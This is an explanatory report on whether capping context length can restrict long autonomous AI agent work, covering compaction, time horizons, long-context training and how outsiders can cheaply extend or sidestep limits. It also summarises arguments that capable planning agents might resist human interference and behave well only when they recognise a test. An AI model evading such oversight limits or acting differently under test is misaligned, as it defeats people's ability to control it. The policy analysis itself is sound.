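# Limiting AI agents by limiting context length, and what the limit costs long reasoning

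## Context windows, agents and the case for a limit

A context window is the largest amount of text that a language model can take into account at once. Developers count it in tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which average about three quarters of an English word. The window has to hold the instructions, any documents the user supplies, the reasoning the model writes before it answers (its chain of thought) and the answer itself.

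Language models increasingly work as agents. An agent runs in a loop in which it acts through tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, receives the results and chooses the next action, sometimes for hours without human intervention. The record of what it has done so far normally sits in the context window. Keeping the window short is therefore a simple way to try to prevent agents from working alone for long, but a long proof or a thousand-page case file needs a long window too. The case for restricting context depends on whether developers can make the limit selective, meaning that it cuts long autonomous work much more than it cuts reasoning and document work.

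### How a coding task fills the window

The software around the model, called the harness, runs the agent's loop and determines what enters the context window. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes this loop in Pi, a coding agent. Suppose a developer asks such an agent to fix a function that miscounts the days in February. The harness first sends the model a request containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the developer's message. The model returns a tool call to run the project's tests. The harness runs them, adds the failure report to the conversation and sends the entire conversation back, because the model retains nothing between requests. The model then makes further calls to open the source file, find where the function is used, change the code and rerun the tests.

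| Step | New text in the window | Tokens added | Tokens in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening request | Instructions, tool descriptions, the developer's message | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Run the tests | Failure report | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| Open the source file | The file's contents | 6,000 | 17,000 |
| Search for uses of the function | Matching lines from other files | 2,000 | 19,000 |
| Change the code | The edit and a confirmation | 1,000 | 20,000 |
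| Run the tests again | Report that all tests pass | 1,000 | 21,000 |

These token counts are illustrative and include the short passages the model writes at each step. The window never holds much more than 21,000 tokens, but the six requests total 96,000 because each repeats everything before it. A context budget is a cap on tokens per model call that an operator or experimenter sets below the model's own window. It limits the 21,000 figure, not the 96,000 total. This agent would exceed a 16,000-token budget when it opened the source file, but it could finish with a budget of 25,000. Providers avoid recomputing the repeated text by storing intermediate results (attention keys and values) in a KV cache, which grows with the length of the context.

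On a longer job, the history eventually outgrows the window unless the harness replaces the older part with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. By default, Earendil's Pi harness keeps about the latest 20,000 tokens word for word and has a model summarize everything older under headings such as the goal, progress so far and key decisions.

### Window sizes and their growth

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model. The model has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. TrustList's directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives limits of 922,000 tokens for input and 128,000 for a single answer. The agent in the example could make about seventy such repairs in a row before it reached the input limit. OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same total context window for the preceding model.

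Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro already offered a context window of a million tokens in 2025, enough for ten copies of the first Harry Potter novel, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI estimated that context lengths were then growing 30-fold a year. The advertised windows of these leading models have grown more slowly since. At 30-fold a year, Gemini 2.5 Pro's million tokens would have grown to well over 100 million by November 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra's window is only 5% larger than Gemini's was.

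Cost is a likely reason that developers limit context windows, and it gives operators a reason to keep contexts short even where no safety rule requires it. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind chose not to release a version of the older Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 10 million tokens because it was too expensive to run. OpenAI charges double the usual price for input and one and a half times the usual price for output on any GPT-6.2 Astra request above 272,000 input tokens. At the rates TrustList gives, a single request that fills the input allowance with new text costs about $15 before any output.

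A model's effective context length, the length up to which it uses its context reliably, is often shorter than the advertised window. Epoch AI cites Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Some models go off course and lose large sums well before the window is full. Effective context length depends heavily on long-context training, the stages that teach a model to use sequences much longer than those in most of its pretraining.

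How much work fits in a context window depends on how the work is recorded. For an agent that works from screenshots, Epoch AI assumes 250 tokens per image and two images a second, so a million tokens last about half an hour. For a person's working day in text, it assumes 30,000 tokens of reading and 60,000 of thinking, or roughly 100,000 in all. At that rate, a million tokens would last about ten working days. Anyone who limits the window to cap an agent's working hours therefore first has to establish what kind of work the agent does.

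### The time horizon

The usual measure of how long a task an agent can manage is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. (For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.) Each agent then attempts every task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write that curve is

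P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, b governs how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A stricter standard gives a shorter horizon. With b = 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent runs or how many tokens it uses. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write in one go code that a person would build up by trial and error. An agent that solves a ten-hour task in a few large steps may fill less of its context window than one that needs hundreds of small steps for a one-hour task.

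A large amount of work does not make a task long in this sense either. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task for METR, and a search for a few facts in ten million words is not a long task, because many workers could share either job. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that "only make sense if you know what you already tried". Such a task requires memory of earlier work, and the argument for a context limit depends on this link between time horizon and memory.

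| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
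| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. Cotra (2026) reports the value for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and warns that the tasks were nearly too easy to tell the newest models apart. By May 2026, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

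In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with results for public models on an extended set of tasks. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the length of task that models can finish continues to double about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new set are estimates. The models did worse on the work in the update that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design evaluations for its own researchers, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

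The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, propagated the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Describing a limit's effect as "it halves the horizon" is also complicated, because a halving removes more ability at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

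Horizons on everyday work appear to be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts those internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. METR would not be surprised by a gap, though it might be by one this large, since it describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work. In a note on misreadings of the measure, it also reports horizons 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software. A rule against week-long autonomous work therefore already affects self-contained programming tasks, but agents still reliably complete only short stretches of ordinary office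 work.

### The argument for a limit and the reply to it

The argument for limiting context length starts from the claim that long autonomous work carries special risk. An agent doing such work needs a record of what it has already done, and the context window holds that record, so a shorter window should shorten the work. There are two objections. Long reasoning and long reading use the same window, so the limit would restrict them too. A harness can also store the agent's record outside the window, which could let the agent keep working despite the limit.

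Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) defend the premise about risk in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*. They focus on long-term planning agents, which prefer one plan to another because they expect it to serve a goal better over a long period. They argue that if developers train a sufficiently capable agent of this kind to maximize reward, it will have an incentive to keep people from interfering with that reward. Safety tests offer little protection, because an agent that recognizes a test can behave well during it. The article therefore proposes that governments ban the development of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

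In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative to agents, a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations rather than act on the world. One part would generate theories to account for data, another would answer questions using those theories, and both would indicate the uncertainty in their output. Researchers could use it to speed up science, and operators could use it to check the actions that agents propose. The design would keep strong reasoning but give up the pursuit of goals, which is close to what a selective context limit is meant to achieve.

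The 2024 article relies on legal permission and control of resources, and the 2025 paper relies on what developers train a system to do. Neither proposes limiting the context window. Such a limit has a practical advantage because an operator can set a number and an inspector can check it without judging the model's goals. But it doesn't directly limit how far ahead an agent plans, which is the source of the danger in the *Science* article. A ten-year plan can fit on one page, so a short window would not keep an agent from forming one. At most, it would make the plan harder to carry out over thousands of steps.

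The least contested part of the argument is that such work needs memory. METR's debugging example shows why, and current models have little memory of their own outside the context window. Epoch AI notes that they retain little over long chats or from one session to the next. The weak point is the claim that the window is the memory, because an agent can keep working after a compaction with only a summary and some recent messages in its window. Compaction may also have contributed to the horizon figures, since METR runs models in whichever harness suits them, including Claude Code and Codex, and Earendil names both as agents that compact long sessions. A defender of the limit can answer that summaries lose a good deal, and Epoch AI concedes some truth to the objection that practical know-how is hard to put into a text summary. Experiments are needed to measure how much an agent loses this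 way.

The recent record gives some support to the sceptics. Models with million-token windows were on sale in 2025. Since then, the longest measured time horizon has grown from GPT-5's three and a half hours to about a work week, although the set of tasks has changed. The leading OpenAI model's window is about the same size as those sold in 2025, so something other than larger windows must account for much of that growth. This does not show that agents could manage with smaller windows, because the comparison did not test them.

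Epoch AI lists longer chains of thought and the checking of long outputs among the benefits of longer contexts, alongside tasks that last weeks or months. A developer who limits context gives up all of these, unless some need much less context than others. Some might, judging by the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its longest possible answer takes up about an eighth of its window, so a limit of 200,000 tokens would leave room for that answer and still cut the history an agent can hold to about a fifth. Document work would suffer more, since 200,000 tokens hold only two copies of the first Harry Potter novel. An agent like Pi could keep working under the same limit, though perhaps not as well, because it needs only a summary and some 20,000 recent tokens to resume.

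## How models are trained for long context, and where a limit could be set

A developer could impose a cap of 200,000 tokens at several stages. It could train the model only on sequences up to that length, or train it on sequences of a million tokens and have its servers reject any request over 200,000. Customers would see much the same product either way, but the choice matters if someone else obtains the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. That person could change a server setting in a minute, but would have to train the model further if it had only been trained on shorter sequences. The amount of extra training depends on how developers give models a long context window.

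### Pretraining on short sequences

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Developers usually divide that text into short sequences. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, gives a sequence length of 8K tokens for this stage, where K stands for 1,024. The model in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) trained on 12 trillion tokens in sequences of 4K. Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents open models from the Allen Institute for AI, so most developers leave it to a later stage.

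Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute because of attention, which relates tokens to one another in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. In each layer, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The model scores a token's query against the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights and uses them to average the values. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. A sequence of n tokens contains about n²/2 pairs to compare, so a sequence 16 times as long needs about 256 times as much attention compute.

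The effect on a whole training run is milder, because the rest of the network needs the same computation per token at any length. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that training a model with 259 million parameters on 10 billion tokens took 27.9 GPU-hours with sequences of 512 tokens and 83.4 GPU-hours with sequences of 32K. Most of the increase came beyond 8K.

A model trained only on short sequences can fail abruptly on longer ones. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters, then tested whether it could retrieve facts hidden in texts twice as long as its training sequences. The model failed all 500 trials on each of three tasks.

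### Stretching the position encoding

The failure comes from the way models represent word order. Most use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. In a head of size d, the model splits each query and key into d/2 pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane and rotates it about the origin by

angle = position × b^(−2i/d)

where i numbers the pairs from 0 to d/2 − 1 and b is a constant called the base. Only the difference between two rotations affects the comparison of a query with a key, so the score reflects how far apart the two tokens are. Pair 0 turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly. With a head size of 128 and a base of 10,000, the slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle.

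In sequences of 8K tokens, the fast pairs complete many circles, so the model encounters every possible angle for them, but the slow pairs complete only part of a circle. In text far beyond 8K tokens, the slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training, and the attention scores become unreliable. Developers therefore slow the rotation so that large distances produce familiar angles. *PoSE* (2023) compares three ways of doing this. If the target length is s times the trained length, these methods change the speed of each pair as follows.

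| Method | New speed, as a multiple of the old | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 1/s for every pair | Distant positions become familiar, but neighbouring tokens are harder to tell apart |
| Raising the base | From 1 for the fastest pair down to 1/s for the slowest | Neighbouring tokens stay distinct, but pairs in the middle can still reach new angles |
| YaRN | (1 − κ)/s + κ, where κ runs from 1 for fast pairs to 0 for slow ones | Fast pairs keep their speed, slow pairs get the full stretch and a ramp joins them |

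*K2-Horizon* raises the base from 500,000 in pretraining to 10 million for sequences of 128K. With a head size of 128, the slowest pair then turns about 19 times more slowly, so position 131,072 produces the angle that position 6,870 produced before, which is well inside the original 8K.

These changes need little training. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) introduced interpolation for Meta's LLaMA models. A few hundred training steps stretched their windows from 2,048 tokens to as many as 32,768, according to the survey *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024). *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) then cut the tokens required by a factor of ten and the training steps by a factor of 2.5. Training without adjustment works much worse. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a model that kept its original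 base while training on longer sequences collapsed past 32K tokens.

The adjustment alone doesn't give a working long window either. Gelberg and colleagues applied YaRN to a model and ran it at up to twice its trained length with no further training. It predicted ordinary text as well as before, but it did no better at retrieval than a model whose input they had cropped to the old length. Their explanation is that heads which match tokens by meaning rely mostly on the slow pairs, and that slowing those pairs even more shifts attention among distant tokens, where the extra window was supposed to help.

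### Continued training on longer documents

After changing the position encoding, developers therefore continue training the model on longer sequences, usually in stages. *K2-Horizon* gives the full schedule for its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters.

| Stage | Sequence length | Rotary base | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8K | 500,000 | 15.1 trillion |
| Mid-training 1 | 32K | 1 million | 1.09 trillion |
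| Mid-training 2 | 128K | 10 million | 503 billion |
| Mid-training 3 | 512K | 10 million | 117 billion |
| Mid-training 4 | 512K | 10 million | 201 billion |

Sequences of 128K or more account for less than 5% of the tokens. Other developers use even less. The Olmo 3 team used 50 billion tokens to extend its 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion to extend its 32-billion-parameter model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes steps at 32K, 65K and 131K, with 50 to 63 billion tokens each. *Olmo 3* notes that recipes vary widely across open models, and that two developers reached 64K and 128K with fewer than 20 billion tokens.

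Most of the text in these stages can still be short, which helps the model keep its other skills. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) says that mathematics, coding and reasoning can all get worse while a model adapts from 4K to 64K tokens, and its developers ran a second stage with a different mix to recover them. Olmo 3's mix was 66% short, high-quality text and 34% long documents. The long documents came largely from scientific PDFs, and the pool held about a million documents of 64K to 128K tokens. The Apertus developers added synthetic tasks by inserting questions and answers into long documents.

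The largest developers are moving away from a separate extension stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes increasing the training sequence length gradually from 4K through 16K and 64K to a million tokens. The successor model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) was trained on 64K-token sequences from the start and on million-token sequences for the last 11 trillion of its 45 trillion training tokens. A rule against "context extension" would have left that model with a window of at least 64K, and a rule on sequence length would have had to apply to pretraining.

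Developers also use these stages to teach reasoning. The ZAYA1 developers trained on 1.2 trillion tokens at 32K, and only 0.8% of that mix was naturally long text. Much of the rest was long chains of thought, code and mathematics. Their report explains that 4K had been too short for such data because developers must drop any reasoning example longer than that, cut off the end and lose the answer, or keep the answer and cut some of the reasoning. K2-Horizon's developers, who already had reasoning data in pretraining, increased its share in these stages and added records of agents at work as soon as they began lengthening the sequences. Capping training sequences at 4K or 8K would therefore harm the teaching of reasoning as well as of agent skills. A cap of 128K would not affect any of the reasoning data that fits in the 32K stage.

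### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on long outputs

Continued pretraining mainly teaches a model to use long text. Developers then train it to produce long text, first by fine-tuning on examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. The fine-tuning examples don't always have to be long. In *From 128K to 4M*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with windows of up to 4 million tokens on examples shorter than 8K and still got strong results on long documents. Reasoning models are usually fine-tuned on longer examples. The ZAYA1 developers, for instance, fine-tuned at 131K.

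In reinforcement learning, the developer directly controls how long the model works. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate versions of the model for different levels of reasoning effort, each with its own context window and length penalty. The versions learned to reason at different lengths. The K2-Horizon team trained five specialists for its largest model, in areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and merged their weights into one model. Long tasks made the team's smaller models prone to repeating themselves in loops, and they needed another round of training to correct this.

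Long attempts also delay feedback. Epoch AI points out that a developer who trains on tasks lasting weeks has to wait weeks to learn whether a new method worked. Larger context windows make such attempts possible but don't shorten the wait.

### What length costs in compute and memory

Context length affects a deployed model's compute and memory use in different ways. Before writing anything, the model processes the whole prompt, a step called prefill. Attention takes up a larger share of this work as the prompt gets longer. *HieraSparse* (2026) reports that it accounts for 50% of prefill time at 64K tokens and 80% at 192K. The model then writes one token at a time, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the attention work per token grows in proportion to context length.

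Memory grows in proportion too, because the server keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token adds one key and one value per head:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

At 131,072 tokens the cache takes up 16 GiB, about as much as the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters at the same precision. At 1,048,576 tokens it takes up 128 GiB. The Nvidia H200 chips that trained K2-Horizon have 141 GB of memory each, so the cache for a single user's million-token context would nearly fill one chip's memory.

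Sparse attention reduces the compute by having each token attend to only some earlier tokens. According to *HiSparse* (2026), *DeepSeek-V3.2*, an earlier model from the same company, showed that a model can learn which tokens to select without losing quality. But selection alone doesn't shrink the stored cache, because a later token may attend to any part of it. *HiSparse* addresses this with a system that reserves the GPU's fast memory for the cache entries that attention reads.

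The DeepSeek-V4 models shrink the cache itself. Some layers merge the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, and for each new token they read only the 512 or 1,024 entries that match it best. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries. Every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens in full. At a million tokens, the cache is about 2% of its size in the example above, which uses a common design with 8 key-value heads of size 128, so 128 GiB would become less than 3 GiB. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs only 890 bytes per token for the part of its cache that grows with length, or less than 1 GB for a million tokens. Going from 4K to a million tokens raises its compute per generated token by only a quarter.

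Linear attention reduces the growth of compute and memory more drastically. Each linear attention layer folds every token into a running state of fixed size, so total compute grows in proportion to length and memory doesn't grow at all. A fixed state cannot hold every detail of a long text, so many designs keep some layers of ordinary attention for exact recall.

Cost has so far unofficially limited context, as with the unreleased version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Compression on this scale weakens that limit. It also undermines any rule that would limit context indirectly by capping each user's memory, because the same memory now holds more than a hundred times as many tokens.

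### Five places to set a limit

A limit can be set on the length of training sequences, the position settings released with the weights, the context window a server offers, the length of a single output, or the total number of tokens used on a task.

| Place | Who controls it | What it restricts | How someone undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained sequence length | The developer, before release | The length up to which the model works reliably | Training the weights further |
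| Position settings | The developer at release, then anyone who runs the weights | The distances that attention can handle | Editing a configuration file, usually followed by some training |
| Served window | Whoever runs the server | The text in one call | Running the weights on another server, or summarizing the history |
| Maximum output | Whoever runs the server | Reasoning and answer in one call | Having the model continue in another call |
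| Total tokens per task | The provider or the operator of the harness | The sum over all calls | Splitting the job into several tasks or accounts |

Position settings are the weakest of the five. They are a few numbers in a file that comes with the weights, and some methods extend the window without any training. *LaMPE* (2025) describes one called Self-Extend, which keeps the positions of the nearest w tokens and gives each group of G more distant tokens a single shared position. This turns a window of n tokens into one of (n − w) × G + w. With n = 8,192, w = 1,024 and G = 8, the new window is 58,368 tokens. The model loses the exact order of distant tokens within a group, but all positions stay within the range it was trained on. *LaMPE* proposes refining this by adapting the mapping to the length of the text.

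A context limit set on the provider's servers is much harder to get around when the provider keeps the model's weights private, because customers cannot change the server. Providers already set such a limit for their own reasons. If the weights are open, the limit applies only to people who use the developer's servers.

Used alone, a low cap on output restricts long reasoning before it restricts agents, which is nearly the opposite of what a selective limit should do. The coding agent in the earlier example wrote a short passage at each of its six steps, so a cap of a few thousand tokens per call would not have affected it, but a model working through a long proof may need tens of thousands of tokens in a single call.

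Only a cap on total tokens measures the length of the whole job, which is 96,000 tokens in the coding example. The operator has to decide whether to count repeated text. If it counts, an agent that keeps a long history uses up its allowance faster than one that summarizes often, although both may do the same work. The operator also has to define what a task is, and a user can start a new session with notes from the old one and claim that it is a new task.

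### Whether a limit on training would hold

Of the five, only the trained length and the position settings are passed on with the weights, and the position settings are easy to change. The case for a built-in limit in an open-weight model therefore rests on the trained length. That case holds only if extending the context length is expensive for outsiders or gives poor results, and published figures show that extending it is cheap.

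| Starting model | Window before and after | Additional training |
|---|---|---|
| Instella, 3 billion parameters | 4K to 128K | 40 billion tokens in two stages |
| Test models of about 7 billion parameters (Bertsch and colleagues) | mostly 8K to 64K | 10 billion tokens |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters (Xu and colleagues) | 128K to 1 million | 1 billion tokens, 1,280 GPU-hours |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters (Xu and colleagues) | 128K to 4 million | 1 billion tokens, about 3,300 GPU-hours |
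| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters (AdaRoPE) | 8K towards 64K | position parameters only, as few as 100 samples |

*Instella* (2025), from the chipmaker AMD, describes the closest match to a deliberately short model. AMD extended its own model, but started from a finished 4K chat model of the kind an outsider could download. The extension had two stages of 20 billion tokens each. The first trained at up to 64K and raised the rotary base from 10,000 to about 515,000. The second trained at up to 256K, twice the intended window, with a base of about 3.7 million.

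Xu and colleagues give the clearest figures for estimating the cost. They used 256 Nvidia H100 chips for about 5 hours to reach a million tokens and 13 hours to reach 4 million, plus half an hour of fine-tuning for each. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $4,200 and $10,400. Their models found a hidden number in every test at every length up to the full window. Average scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed within about a point of the original model's 61.5. These figures understate the cost of starting from 4K, because Meta had already paid to train the starting model to use 128K tokens.

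In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models on 140 billion tokens each, then extended every one to 64K with 10 billion more, using about 170,000 H100-hours in total. This allows a rough check on the compute needed to extend a model trained on shorter sequences. Spread evenly over the tokens, the total works out to about 440 hours per extension, or somewhat more because long sequences take extra compute, so a hobbyist with a few thousand dollars could afford one.

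A regulator who tried to catch such work by watching for training runs on long sequences would largely miss two methods. *AdaRoPE* (2026) leaves the weights frozen and tunes only the speeds and scaling of the rotations, on as few as 100 samples, and it outperforms YaRN on long-context tasks in that setting. Gelberg and colleagues remove the position encoding from a finished model and continue training at the original length, without any long sequences, so that the model learns to infer order without the encoding. After 20 billion tokens of this training, Llama 2's average on three long-document tests rose from 20.0 to a still modest 26.1, compared with 19.1 for YaRN applied without further training.

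The stronger argument for a training limit is that a model with an extended window can pass a simple retrieval test and still handle real work badly. Xu and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 that the company Gradient had earlier extended to a million tokens, using 1.4 billion tokens of training. The model found the hidden number every time but did poorly on tests with more realistic questions. It also averaged 37.4 on the standard tests, compared with 40.8 for ProLong, another extended Llama 3, though part of that gap may come from the older starting model. The results fit the warning in the Instella-MoE report that careless extension weakens mathematics and reasoning. Xu and colleagues avoided this loss in their own extension, which suggests that it comes from a poor training recipe rather than from extension itself.

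Developers of large models also do far more long-context training than any of these outsiders. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on 318 billion tokens at a context length of 512K, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 11 trillion at a million, compared with Xu and colleagues' 1 billion. If that extra training keeps an agent coherent over hundreds of steps, limiting it could leave outsiders with models that can retrieve facts from a long context but cannot do long work. The extension studies do not show whether it does, because they test retrieval, question answering, summarization and text prediction, but not agents.

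A developer could also design a model so that its context is hard to extend. Bertsch and colleagues varied four features that leading open models already use: normalizing queries and keys, sharing keys and values between heads, restricting most layers to the latest 4K tokens, and pretraining at 4K instead of 8K. Each feature alone usually reduced long-context performance only slightly, but combinations reduced it a great deal. After identical extension training, the models' scores on a long-context benchmark at 32K ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens of extension training than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. Before extension, the models had scored nearly the same on ordinary tests.

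That is the best evidence for a durable limit in the weights, but the damage appears at 32K, in document questions and learning from examples, uses that a selective limit should protect. The resistance is also relative, since even the worst model improved with more training, and no run in the study used more than 50 billion tokens. An outsider could instead start from a different open model that extends well, so a limit of this kind would hold only if every capable open model had it.

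A developer could leave long agent tasks out of training but keep long documents and long chains of thought. This may be more selective than limiting the length of all training. Developers can already divide reinforcement learning by type of work, as with K2-Horizon's separate specialists. Leaving out these tasks might not prevent long agent work, because a model that reasons well over 100,000 tokens may carry much of that skill into agent work, and outsiders could add the missing tasks themselves. But they would have to build environments and scoring for long tasks, which is harder than downloading long documents.

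## What a short window rules out in principle

The difference between a computation's time and its space determines whether limiting the context window restricts how much work a model can do, or only how much text it uses in one call. Time is the number of steps from start to finish, and space is the most information the computation has to hold at any one moment.

Adding up a million prices takes a million steps but only requires remembering a running total and a place in the list. Hearing a million names and repeating them backwards takes a similar number of steps but requires remembering every name.

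Computer scientists define time and space with the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one cell at a time according to a fixed table of rules. Its time is the number of moves it makes, and its space is the number of cells it uses. A machine with little space can still run for a very long time. For example, a counter made of 50 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, can go through about 10^15 values before it repeats.

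### The window as memory

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that the context window corresponds to space:

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)] for s(n) ≥ n

n is the length of the input, and s(n) is the window available for inputs of that length. The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and fixed numerical precision can solve with a window proportional to s(n). The transformer can use only the latest tokens that fit in the window, but it can write any number of tokens before it answers. The right side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with a number of tape cells proportional to s(n). The condition s(n) ≥ n ensures that the input fits. Most earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation used a window that grew with the number of steps, so longer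 work seemed always to need a longer window.

The proof has two halves. In the first, a Turing machine simulates the transformer. It keeps the latest s tokens on its tape, computes the next token in scratch space, appends it, deletes the oldest token and wipes the scratch space. However long it runs, the number of cells it needs is only proportional to s.

In the second half, a transformer imitates a Turing machine by way of a Post machine, a simple computer whose only memory is a queue. At each step the Post machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. It stores the Turing machine's tape in the queue as a loop. Moving right along the tape takes one queue operation, but moving left requires moving almost every symbol from the front of the queue to the back. A computation of t steps in s cells can therefore take about t × s queue operations.

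A context window works like such a queue, because each new token enters at one end while the oldest drops out at the other. Li and Wang's transformer needs only one layer with one attention head. The head reads the symbol from the oldest token and the machine's current state from the newest, and the rest of the layer applies the rule table to produce the next token. This takes t × s reasoning steps, so with a window of 10,000 tokens the work could take 10,000 times as long.

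A follow-up, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025), removed most of those extra steps by replacing the single queue with many queues of increasing size. The simulation takes t × s^c steps, where c shrinks as the model gets more layers and attention heads. With 6,000 heads across all layers, a realistic number for a large model, c is 0.002 for a Turing machine with two tapes. A window of a million tokens multiplies the number of steps by about 1.03, apart from a constant factor.

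### A puzzle with 50 variables

A logic puzzle might have 50 statements, each true or false, and 215 clues that each restrict three of the statements. The simplest method is to try every combination. The model can write the current combination as a 50-digit binary number and add one to get the next. It also needs the puzzle and its place in the list of clues. All of this fits in a few thousand tokens, but there are 2^50 combinations, or about 1.1 × 10^15.

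A chain of thought that kept every attempt would need a window at least a billion times as large as GPT-6.2 Astra's. A model that dropped each failed attempt could do the same work in a window of a few thousand tokens, limited only by time and money. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, give the output speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as about 65 tokens a second and its price as $50 per million output tokens. Even at one token per combination, the search would take about 550,000 years and cost $56 billion. Better methods rule out many combinations at once, but on hard puzzles the number of steps they take still far exceeds the amount of memory they need.

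A cap on the window therefore limits how much a model holds at once but not how long it works. Only a cap on total tokens would stop this search. Even computations that seem to need a lot of memory can use far fewer memory cells than steps. Li and Wang cite a 2025 proof by Williams that any computation of t steps can run in space of about √(t log t). A trillion-step job would need at most several million cells, although it might take far more steps because it would have to recompute results it could not store.

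### Erasing finished work

An ordinary chain of thought doesn't exploit this gap, because everything the model writes stays in the window. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to erase finished work. The model writes one marker when it opens a sub-problem, another between the working and the result, and a third when it closes the sub-problem. At the third marker, the software deletes the working and the markers, leaving only the result. Sub-problems can contain other sub-problems, so a model that has explored a whole branch of a logic puzzle can reduce it to the word "false".

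The effect on sequence length is large. The model solves all three puzzles below by search, and in the quantified version of the logic puzzle it must also determine whether some statements hold for every value of others.

| Task | Longest sequence without erasing | Longest sequence with erasing |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzle, 10 variables | 13,804 tokens | 2,507 tokens |
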